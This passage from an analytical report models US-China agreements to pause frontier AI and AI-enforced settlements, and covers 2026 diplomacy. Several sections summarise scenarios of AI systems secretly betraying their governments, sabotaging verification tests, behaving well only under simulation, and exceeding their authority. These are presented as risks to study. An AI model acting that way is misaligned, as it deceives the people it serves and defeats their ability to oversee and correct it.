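| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
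| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has the leader's computing power | Never |

Cooperation doesn't fail at month 31.8, because the game no longer applies from then on. The planned pause lasts 36 months, so the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout begun that late could succeed.

Safety research makes the agreement more valuable, which helps it last longer. In Gan's simulations, if the follower did as much safety research as the leader during a 36-month pause, the risk of catastrophe would fall by about a third. Applying the same reduction to the game lowers the assumed risk from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the value of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each state then has less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. The inspectors who verify the pause might also be able to check the safety research at little extra cost.

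An agreement can end sooner when the leader is in a stronger position. If the leader expected to hold 55 per cent of control in a race, it would also hold 55 per cent under the agreement. The follower would then gain less from cooperating, while a successful breakout would still give it everything. Deterring the follower from breaking out would require a response window of 8.9 months, up from 6.9.

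Export controls could make an agreement easier or harder to enforce. Gan finds that slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, which makes enforcement easier. But if the same controls also raised the leader's share of control to 55 per cent, the catch-up time needed for the agreement to hold would rise by two months, more than the 1.5 months gained. Better security at the leader's laboratories might help more, since halving the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's methods lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months.

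Near-equal rivals may be unable to start an agreement. A follower that is six months behind, but has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't depend on the leader's methods, would catch up in 4.4 months. Monitoring at the original price would then cost too much from the first day, but an agreement could start at half that price. If the two states had equally capable systems, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead immediately, so an agreement would be possible only if a small lead were harmless. If a six-month lead were decisive, the agreement could never start. If it took a 12-month lead to be decisive, the agreement could hold until month 12.4.

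A leader that waits for better terms while its rival catches up may lose the chance of an enforceable pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. That lead alone isn't enough to predict how quickly China could catch up during a pause, which in Gan's model also depends on China's chips and on how much it relies on American research.

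### How far the dates can be trusted

The results depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also illustrative. Racing remains an equilibrium even after both states have signed and paid for monitoring, because each does better by cheating if it expects the other to cheat.

In the model, monitoring that is just strong enough to deter a breakout would still miss 68 per cent of breakouts until it was too late. Such monitoring would discourage a government that weighs the payoffs as the model assumes, but a reckless government that tried to break out anyway would probably succeed. Reducing a breakout's chance of success to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would cost each state about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

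Another assumption is that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start of the pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the level of top human experts first, in month 39.6. Breaking out is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is itself valuable, for example because the follower can use it militarily before the leader retakes the lead.

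The game's risks of catastrophe are milder than those in Gan's full scenario, which puts the risk at 2.3 per cent for a 36-month pause and 80 per cent for a race. The higher risks make an agreement more valuable but harder to enforce. With an 80 per cent risk, restarting after a breakout would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 to the leader, while waiting would be worth at least 0. The leader would therefore let the follower go ahead, and the leader's threat to restart would not deter the follower. Safety research during the pause slowly lowers the risk from a race, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

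If a race carried a lower risk of 28 per cent, the threat to restart would be believable from the beginning, but avoiding the race would be worth less. The agreement could then hold for only the first few days. If monitoring cost half as much, it could hold until month 5.3.

In the high-risk case, the agreement would have to be protected for its first six months by something other than the threat to race. MIRI's draft allows members to respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. A government that would rather wait than restart a deadly race might still be willing to impose sanctions. Its threat to attack would be less believable, for the same reasons critics give against deterrence by sabotage.

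### Inspections that help an enemy

Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources such as staff and equipment. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections thorough enough to show a state is complying can also reveal secrets that help a rival attack it. If no level of inspection reassures one side without endangering the other, the two will keep arming even though both would prefer a limit. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where American intelligence agencies used United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. This gave him a reason to fear inspectors whether or not he had anything to hide.

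In Gan's game, monitoring reduces each state's gain from the pause from 1.5 to about 0.64 at the start. If we add the security lost through inspections to the game, either state would refuse to sign if its loss exceeded that remaining gain, even though the pause itself would be worth far more to it than a race.

Inspectors monitoring AI might learn a company's methods, where the data centres are most vulnerable to attack, or what the armed forces use AI for. MIRI's draft concedes that verification risks leaking sensitive information and that the agreement would give up the American lead. Plan A goes further by making AI research public, so that no one can hide a dangerous breakthrough. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on the plan, notes that companies would lose their intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead. Publishing the research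 could also make the pause harder to enforce, because a follower that knew all the leader's methods would need less time to catch up in a breakout, unless the inspectors had firm control of its chips.

Devices that confirm a data centre is following the rules without revealing the model or the data would ease this problem. An inspector may need to know only that a group of chips is running an approved model and not training a new one. But each government would have to trust that the devices report nothing else and that its rival hasn't tampered with them.

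### Chips that enforce the rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes building the rules into the chips. A secure processor inside a tamper-resistant case would check what each chip is doing. One version would give other states a reliable record of how the chip had been used. Another would block prohibited work, and the states would have to approve any change to the rules jointly.

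The paper uses game theory to argue that an agreement covering all AI chips could remain stable under reasonable assumptions about what states want and how likely a catastrophe is. The response window helps explain why. A government that wanted to break out would first have to replace its chips or defeat their protections, which would take time and might alert its rival. New chips would follow the same rules, so growing computing power would no longer shorten the response window. States could also worry less about whether threats to restart were believable, because the chips would block much of the prohibited work anyway.

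*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes an even stronger arrangement, in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. The paper does not assume that such infrastructure will be available. It predicts that without it, great powers would have few material reasons to comply, apart from the damage that cheating would do to their reputations.

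The power to shut down a rival's chips would also be a dangerous weapon. If the rival's hospitals, banks and armed forces depended on those chips, a government could threaten to withhold its key during an unrelated dispute over trade or Taiwan. Rules that stopped only large training runs and left existing systems working would give it less leverage. MIRI's draft supports developing tamper-resistant mechanisms but says they are still at an early stage. It also argues that inspectors need to find the existing chips first, since an owner could decline to update a chip they hadn't found.

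### When a state may leave

Governments are more willing to sign an agreement that they can leave. The ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, allowed a state to withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. In December 2001 the United States gave notice because it wanted to build defences against countries such as North Korea, not because of a problem with verification. It left in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, another arms treaty.

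An AI agreement would face similar pressure if a country outside it began to catch up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a scenario in which such a country acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The members would need to be free to resume development before the data centre was finished. Since the fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, the paper recommends a four-month notice period. That is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. The right length would change if construction became faster or members could prevent outsiders from getting chips.

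MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice before a state withdraws. During that time, the council could act to ensure that the departing state did not keep the means to pursue superintelligence, and the state would have to cooperate. This gives the remaining members far more protection than a four-month period. But a government might refuse to sign on those terms, or might decide to cheat rather than give notice.

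An agreement also needs a way to end once it has succeeded. None of the treaties surveyed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. For AI, the paper considers a fixed expiry date, which is easy to verify but encourages a rush before the deadline, the danger Forethought saw in temporary deals. It also considers a panel of experts to judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might disagree with the panel and resent the loss of control. The paper recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would decide what conditions AI development must meet. Members could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

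MIRI's draft suggests several possible conditions for lifting the limits, including a years-long record of success in research on controlling AI and an established consensus that the methods would work for superintelligence. Meeting these conditions would be better evidence of safety than reaching a fixed end date, but people could argue for years over whether they had been met. Under the draft's consensus rule, either the United States or China could also refuse to lift the limits for reasons unrelated to safety. The country that was ahead might prefer to keep the pause if it was satisfied with its lead, and the country that was behind might do the same if it expected to lose a resumed race.

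## Settlements enforced by AI systems

Under the agreements considered so far, each state keeps its own armed forces and AI programme, so a state that becomes strong enough can stop complying. Citizens who sign a contract have less to fear from each other because a court can enforce it. *Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative essay posted on LessWrong in 2026, argues that AI systems could do for states what courts and police do for citizens. It credits the idea to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", named after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Spartan fear of Athens's growing power.

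Military competition is expensive, and rival states could spend the money elsewhere if they all disarmed. But a state that disarms has to trust promises that its neighbours can break. The American states solved this problem by handing their military power to a federal government, but rival great powers have never had a common authority they would trust with that much force. The essay suggests that an AI system in charge of weapons could offer a strong guarantee that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, a guarantee no human institution can offer.

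This would require AI systems that can construct a deal and leaders who trust those systems. The author expects trust to grow as armies and economies come to depend on AI. A leader would then hear the case for a settlement from systems that already run critical functions. The leader wouldn't need to trust them absolutely, because the settlement only has to be better than having no agreement. The author thinks a billion "saintly" human-level systems, rather than superhuman ones, might be enough if the alternatives were dire.

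The process would end with one AI-run body holding all serious military power. The essay describes this as one of two plausible ends to the competition for control of the future. The other is that a single actor outgrows the rest and dominates them.

### Earlier versions of the idea

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could serve as commitment devices, and cites work in game theory going back to 1984. One of the papers it cites, by Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), considers players who each submit a computer program to play for them, and each program can read the other before it moves. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, holding back together was worth 50 to each state and racing together 44. Both states could submit the same program, which holds back if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise. A state that submitted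 anything else would face a rival that races, and would get 44 at most. Cooperation is therefore stable in a single round with no outside enforcer, but each state must be sure that the program it read is the one its rival will run.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes another route, in which agents delegate decisions to a trusted third party. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, comes closest to the later essay. It suggests that countries with serious disagreements could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise between their aims and give those systems the military means to enforce it.

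*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, has two endings, and both include a treaty enforced by AI systems. In one, the American and Chinese AI systems have secretly stopped serving their governments. They persuade both countries to replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish but serves the two systems that designed it. It later kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the American system is loyal, but the Chinese one offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. China's leaders see only a decoy treaty, whose enforcement mechanism also enforces the secret deal.

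The story shows a weakness in the proposal: AI negotiators that understand far more than the governments they represent could betray them by choosing terms that suit themselves. Because the story is made up, it can't show how likely this is.

### Binding one's own government

Forethought describes AI systems that a state could empower to punish the state itself, doing enough damage to its own country to make breaking a deal unattractive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a state gets 80 by racing alone and 50 by complying. A system certain to destroy more than 30 of that 80 would make complying the better choice, even without a threat from the rival.

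The rival would have to believe that the system will act and that its owner can't disable it. The owner has physical control of the machines and plenty of time to look for a way to bypass them. Letting the rival's inspectors examine the system would help, but they might also learn how to set it off. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that current training methods sometimes fail to make AI systems behave as intended, and that countries don't yet have the tools to show one another that their systems have particular properties.

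*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that a state could also use the same technology for extortion and brinkmanship. In the running example, the leader could install a system that will keep racing unless the follower accepts 25 of the 100. The follower expects only 20 from a race, so it should give in. If both states installed such systems at the same time, their demands would conflict, as in Schelling's example of the crossed letters, and neither government could back down. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts that a country might commit itself in this way to refusing any deal.

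### Retaliation without a decision

An AI system could have the authority to punish the other side for violating a settlement. In Forethought's version, both powers agree to grow in proportion to each other, and each has AI systems that retaliate on the same scale as any violation, even if doing so no longer benefits their own country. The closest precedent is "Dead Hand", a Soviet system from the 1980s for launching nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the leadership.

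Automatic retaliation could make otherwise unbelievable threats credible, such as the threat in Gan's model to restart a very dangerous race. If the leader could not stop its own system from restarting the race, the follower would have to take the threat seriously. But a false alarm would then start a race that both sides expect to be disastrous. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. An automatic system would need to recognise false alarms at least as well as he did.

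Proportionate responses are safer than all-or-nothing ones, but two systems that respond this way can keep retaliating against each other. If a false alarm triggers a response that does 5 units of damage, and each later response does 90 per cent as much as the one before, the total damage is 50 units. If each response does 10 per cent more than the last, the damage grows without limit. To limit the damage, the systems would need to leave some apparent violations unpunished, which would allow small-scale cheating. The scheme also fails if a single violation can be decisive, and Forethought worries that a state could secretly amass the technology for such a violation.

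### An enforcer that belongs to neither side

The United States and China could instead jointly build an impartial military controlled by AI systems that are bound to the treaty. Forethought explains that nobody has managed this with people in charge because capturing an enforcer strong enough to matter becomes the most valuable prize in the world. Jointly designed AI systems could in principle resist tampering and be easy to check, which would make capture much harder.

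The strength the enforcer needs would depend on how much military force the states keep. If each has forces of strength 40, an enforcer of strength 20 would give the victim of an attack a 60 to 40 advantage. If a surprise attack could knock out the victim's forces, the enforcer would need a strength of more than 40. If both states disarmed completely, as *Freeing Thucydides* imagines, no one could resist an enforcer that went wrong.

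*AI 2027* describes a treaty between two countries that is enforced by an AI running on their computing hardware. Both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only the treaty's AI, and they do so at the same pace so that neither gains by stopping halfway. Inspectors don't have to find every old chip, because once the treaty's AI runs on a large majority of the chips in both countries, a government that wants to attack must first defeat that AI within its own borders.

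*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more limited form of third-party enforcement, using the tamper-resistant chips discussed in connection with a pause. The chips could enforce rules about AI development but could not stop an invasion, so they would suit an agreement to limit AI better than one to divide power permanently.

### Building the AI together

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes removing the two powers' reason to race. Goldstein and Salib think limits on AI are harder to accept than limits on missiles. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, but one that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines and economic growth that AI would bring. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so the leading state could let the other catch up immediately by sharing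 its model. A promise to share would not be enough, because either state could keep a better model for itself.

The proposed solution is to merge a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would channel their AI investments into the joint laboratory and help it build the world's largest stock of computing power. If the laboratory stayed ahead of everyone else, neither government could gain by holding back an inferior model. Each country would get a version adapted to its own politics and values, and the two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

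The equal split may be the hardest part. Goldstein and Salib point out that the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a tiny fraction as many copies as its rival. In *AI 2027*, the United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power by late 2027. If the real figure were similar, the United States would have to transfer many chips to China or wait while China built more. A government could also secretly improve on the laboratory's discoveries at home, so both countries would still need to monitor each other's chips. The laboratory could be careful only while no outsider was close behind.

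### How likely a failure can a state accept?

None of these designs is certain to work. Forethought's resource model, in which winning the race is worth 4 to a state and losing is worth 0, gives a rough idea of how much risk a government could accept. An even split gives each state 5,000 of the 10,000 units, worth 3.699 on the same logarithmic scale. Suppose enforcement fails with probability f and leaves the state with 1 unit, as losing the race would. A state with probability p of winning the race prefers the settlement if

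(1 − f) × 3.699 > 4p,

which means that f has to be below 1 − 4p/3.699.

| Leader's chance of winning | Highest failure chance the leader accepts | Highest failure chance the follower accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 46% |
| 60% | 35% | 57% |
| 70% | 24% | 68% |
| 80% | 13% | 78% |
| 90% | 3% | 89% |

If the two states are equally likely to win, both would accept an enforcer that is only slightly more likely to work than to fail. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it wants an enforcer that is at least 87 per cent reliable, while the follower would accept one that is only 25 per cent reliable. As before, these results come from assumed payoffs.

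Offering the leader a larger share only slightly raises the risk of failure it would accept. If it got 7,000 units instead of 5,000, it would accept a 17 per cent chance of failure instead of 13 per cent. Even if it got everything, it would refuse a settlement with more than a 20 per cent chance of failing, because it has only a 20 per cent chance of losing the race. Any state would refuse a settlement, whatever the terms, if the enforcer were more likely to ruin it than the race is.

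A more dangerous race should make the leader willing to accept a less reliable settlement. If the race had a 20 per cent risk of a catastrophe that ruined both states, and the settlement removed that risk, the leader would accept up to a 31 per cent chance that the settlement fails. But if the danger is that people can't control advanced AI, an AI enforcer with weapons may be just as dangerous. If the same flaw would ruin everyone with or without a settlement, it doesn't affect the leader's choice, and the leader would again accept only a 13 per cent chance of other failures.

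A government that values resources linearly values an even split no more than an even chance of winning everything. If there were no risk of catastrophe, it would therefore reject any settlement that might fail.

### When a failure would help the other side

The calculation includes only one state's outcomes, so it gives the same answer whether a failure ruins both states or ruins only that state and gives the other everything. Governments would treat these two kinds of failure very differently. Both would have a reason to look for a programming error that could ruin them both, and to share what they find. But if one side's engineers have planted a hidden instruction, their government wants it to stay hidden, and the other side can't trust its help with testing.

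A state that knows it has not tampered with the AI enforcer can only lose from tampering. It therefore minds the risk more than a state that was equally likely to gain or lose, for which the result would be no worse than a race. Suppose neither state has tampered and both put the chance of an accident at 10 per cent. If each also thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other has tampered, each sees a total risk of 50 per cent, more than the 46 per cent it would accept. Both then refuse a settlement that they would sign if each knew the other had not tampered.

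Concern about relative gains makes this worse. Under Grieco's formula with a sensitivity of 0.5, a failure that ruins both states still counts as 0, but one that gives the rival everything counts as −2. At even odds, a state would then accept at most a 30 per cent chance of the rival gaining everything.

A state that finds a settlement attractive because it is cautious should also be less inclined to tamper with the enforcer. On the logarithmic scale, going from half the resources to all of them adds only 0.3 to the value of the settlement. If failing to capture the enforcer would return both states to an even race, a state should try only if it is at least 85 per cent sure of succeeding. A state that values resources linearly would lose nothing by trying, so the government with the least to gain from an honest settlement is also the most tempted to seize the enforcer.

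### Can anyone check the enforcer?

*Freeing Thucydides* argues that advanced AI systems could inspect each other's weights, train a successor together or keep the weights in joint custody, none of which human institutions can do with human minds. It acknowledges that inspecting a model's weights doesn't by itself reveal how the model will behave, that someone could subtly sabotage a jointly trained system, and that any tool for checking the system needs checking too. But it argues that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal worthwhile.

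*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to evade verification, and a state would have even more reason to do so if it could gain control of the AI enforcing the agreement. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats suspect that China's AI is only pretending to be loyal and offer China a set of tests. China runs the tests on its own computers, and the AI passes. The Americans then ask whether the AI sabotaged the tests, since it already runs security at China's data centres, and the talks make no progress. Any government that lets an AI manage its computers before checking it could likewise be unable to show that the AI had not sabotaged the tests.

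Forethought's 2023 paper proposes that many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds should judge difficult questions independently and follow the majority. If three systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of error, the majority is wrong only about 3 per cent of the time. But voting doesn't help if a saboteur has altered all three systems or the same flaw in training affects them all.

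A permanent settlement also needs a very reliable enforcer. An enforcer with a 1 per cent chance of ruinous failure each year would reach the leader's 13 per cent limit in about 14 years. To stay within that limit for a century, the yearly chance would have to be below about 0.15 per cent. These figures treat a failure decades from now as being as bad as one today. Engineers would need to see about 2,000 years of operation without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance was that low. They could run many simulations at once, but an AI that could tell a simulation from real command might behave well only in the simulation.

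Recent experience gives governments little reason to trust AI systems with weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that training does not always produce the behaviour developers intend, and in 2026 AI agents exceeded their authority in several incidents.

Nobody designed these agents to enforce a treaty, so the incidents don't give us a value for f. But an enforcer would have to respect the limits of its authority with far more at stake. Today, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would find it hard to justify an estimate of f below 13 per cent, though a lower estimate might be reasonable for an enforcer built after years of further research.

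### Would leaders hand over the weapons?

The great powers have rejected an international enforcer before. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed a United Nations authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activities, beginning with uranium mines. It would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones.

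The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy atomic bombs before negotiating controls, and it insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

According to the table above, the Soviet Union, as the follower, should have been easier to persuade than the United States, the leader. But it was already working on a bomb, so it had reason to expect much better than ruin if the talks failed. It also had reason to fear that an enforcer would favour the United States, whose friends had most of the votes at the United Nations. And even after giving up their bombs, the Americans would still have known how to build more.

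An AI enforcer with fixed terms would address the Soviet worry about being outvoted, since no majority could redirect it. The two sides would still disagree about who should disarm first. The leading power would also keep its knowledge of how to build advanced AI, unless it shared its research.

*Freeing Thucydides* cites the American federation and the European Union as evidence that states can create an authority over themselves. Both examples are encouraging, but the American states had just fought a war on the same side, and EU members have kept their own armies. The essay's better argument is that governments may have delegated much of their military to AI before any settlement. However, a government that trusts an AI it built to defend the country might still not trust one that could overrule it.

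### What a settlement would make permanent

The essay predicts that small agreements will grow into comprehensive ones, perhaps very quickly. It argues that once states accept the terms, they would all rather give up military power for good than leave the balance open to a later challenge. But Fearon's work on bargaining suggests that states will hold out longer over terms they can never revise.

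Forethought's 2023 paper argues that an AI-run institution with no military rivals could enforce a settlement for millions of years if most of the world's powers set it up. Such an institution could avoid most of the things that have brought down past governments, including invasion, the death of rulers, revolts by their own supporters and new technologies that changed people's values. It could store exact copies of its rules in many places, and restart an unaltered copy of an AI system to decide a difficult case. The paper expresses more confidence about storing the rules than about keeping AI systems loyal to them, because learning new things might gradually change the systems' goals.

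Whoever holds power when an AI-enforced settlement is signed would decide which terms become permanent. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that if the AI systems are loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could permanently take everything from everyone else. Their own citizens could then lose as much as the people of countries that took no part in the negotiations. An AI enforcer that protected each government from overthrow would also remove one of the few ways people have got rid of dictators.

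Having no agreement may also lead to an outcome as permanent as a settlement enforced by AI systems. A power that won a decisive strategic advantage could impose its values on the world and never have to compromise. Forethought argues that even two surviving political systems would be better than one, because people could compare them and might be able to leave one for the other. This is a good reason to prefer a settlement to a single winner, but it doesn't make the settlement fair to those it leaves out.

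The parties could limit how much they fix in advance, for example by having the enforcer prevent only attacks and secret weapons programmes and leave politics and culture alone. The settlement could also include a way to change the rules. Forethought's 2023 paper suggests that an institution could be stable against all changes except those that people endorse, such as by democratic vote. But any procedure for changing the rules could also be used to capture the enforcer. Without a veto, each power has to worry that the other will find a way to rewrite the terms, but if both have one, the original terms may last forever.

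### War before agreement

A reader of *Freeing Thucydides* objected that as the stakes rise, states may find the risk of losing intolerable and fight before reaching an agreement. The essay accepts that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but says that higher stakes also increase the pressure to negotiate. Judging by Forethought's model, both could be right, depending on when an enforcer becomes available.

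Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so the race is worth 3.2 to it and 0.8 to the follower. The follower could attack, which would make the odds even but carry a 40 per cent risk of ruining both states. An attack is worth 1.2 to each state, so the follower prefers it to racing. If a trustworthy enforcer is available, this threat makes a settlement easier to reach, because the leader compares the settlement with 1.2 instead of 3.2. The leader would then accept an even split with up to a 68 per cent chance of failure.

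If the enforcer is still a year away, the follower has to decide whether to wait. By then the leader's chance of winning may have risen to 90 per cent, and an attack by the follower may no longer work. The leader would then refuse any settlement with more than a 10 per cent chance of failing, even if the follower offered it everything. A follower that expects the enforcer to be less than 90 per cent reliable therefore does better to attack now. The leader could promise to sign next year anyway, but it would have no reason to keep the promise. To avoid a war, it would have to stop its lead from growing until the enforcer was ready, for example by accepting a verified pause.

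## How the United States and China have bargained over AI so far

The United States and China have agreed to much less on AI than a verified pause or a jointly built enforcer. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American Treasury secretary also said the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. Neither country had accepted a limit on how capable its AI systems may become.

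### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. Officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. The United States said afterwards it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the Geneva meeting stalled. They recommend that future delegations pair senior officials with technical experts.

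In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement gave neither side a way to check whether the other complied. Neither side had to give up much, either, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine.

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists an order for 200 Boeing aircraft and renewed sales of beef and poultry but does not mention AI. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, answering a question at a press briefing, said the presidents had also agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He called the two countries the "two leading AI powers". One possible reason for the difference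 is that such talks raise the status only of the state that is behind in AI. But the White House may simply have thought American voters cared more about aircraft and beef.

### The Washington summit

The United States and China held the first AI talks of Trump's second term in September 2026, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up an incident channel. Holding the AI and trade talks together makes it easier to exchange concessions between them, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt both. The two countries extended their trade truce by only two months, to January 2027.

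Xi visited Washington later that month, and both governments published the results on 26 September. The American fact sheet, which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for incidents and a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives almost the same terms.

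The two versions differ most clearly in what they call the technology. The White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese version uses "AI" throughout, and China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to the Indian newspaper Mint. If the channel's rules used the American term without defining it, the two governments could later disagree about whether the rules covered an accident with an ordinary AI system.

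They also disagree about what the dialogue is for. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said that the United Nations should have a central role, as Yeni Şafak reports in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026) quotes him in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* and adds that the American fact sheet does not define "incident". Both governments could sign without settling either question because the terms are vague.

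The United States and China still have to settle practical questions about how they would notify each other of serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report such incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need technical staff for the job.

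### The November meeting

Before the November talks, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of the dialogue both governments had scheduled for that month, or whether the incident channel is working yet. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, but it mentions neither the incident channel nor military AI.

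The day after the meeting, Bessent described its most specific result on television. He said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, no written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By 28 November neither government had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

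If China understands the pledge as Bessent does, it goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But its effect depends heavily on what "involved" means. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but has little control over it. If taken seriously, the pledge would also rule out AI-enforced settlements that rely on automatic military retaliation.

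### What Washington's statements suggest

After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said it led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that a country in the lead doesn't open up its technology to others, according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes a smaller lead of about seven months. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

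Taken at face value, these statements imply that Trump places a high value on having no agreement, since he expects to win the race and seems to think a catastrophe is unlikely. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's belief in the American lead also gives him more room to approve talks.

American conservatives outside the government make a similar case. The Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* argues that the United States should avoid agreements that exchange lasting strategic advantages for temporary diplomatic gains. That advice is sensible if the advantage would last. But if China would catch up anyway, the United States should compare an agreement with the smaller lead it can expect to have later.

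Some of the people building AI want to slow down. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Employees of AI companies have also called for a slower pace, and an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, added to the pressure.

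The pressure continued after the Shenzhen meeting. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay on 22 November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times more capable than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA.

These calls have not visibly changed the administration's position, but they could affect its bargaining strength. Suppose American companies slowed down on their own, lowering the leader's no-agreement value in the running example from 40 to 30. An even split of the surplus would then give the leader 55 instead of 60. An administration that wants the best terms therefore has a reason to resist slowing down alone, even if it would accept a mutual slowdown. But if the slowdown also prevented a catastrophe,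 it could easily be worth more than the 5 points lost. The global cooperation Amodei calls for would avoid some of this loss, because China would have to slow down too.

### What Beijing's statements suggest

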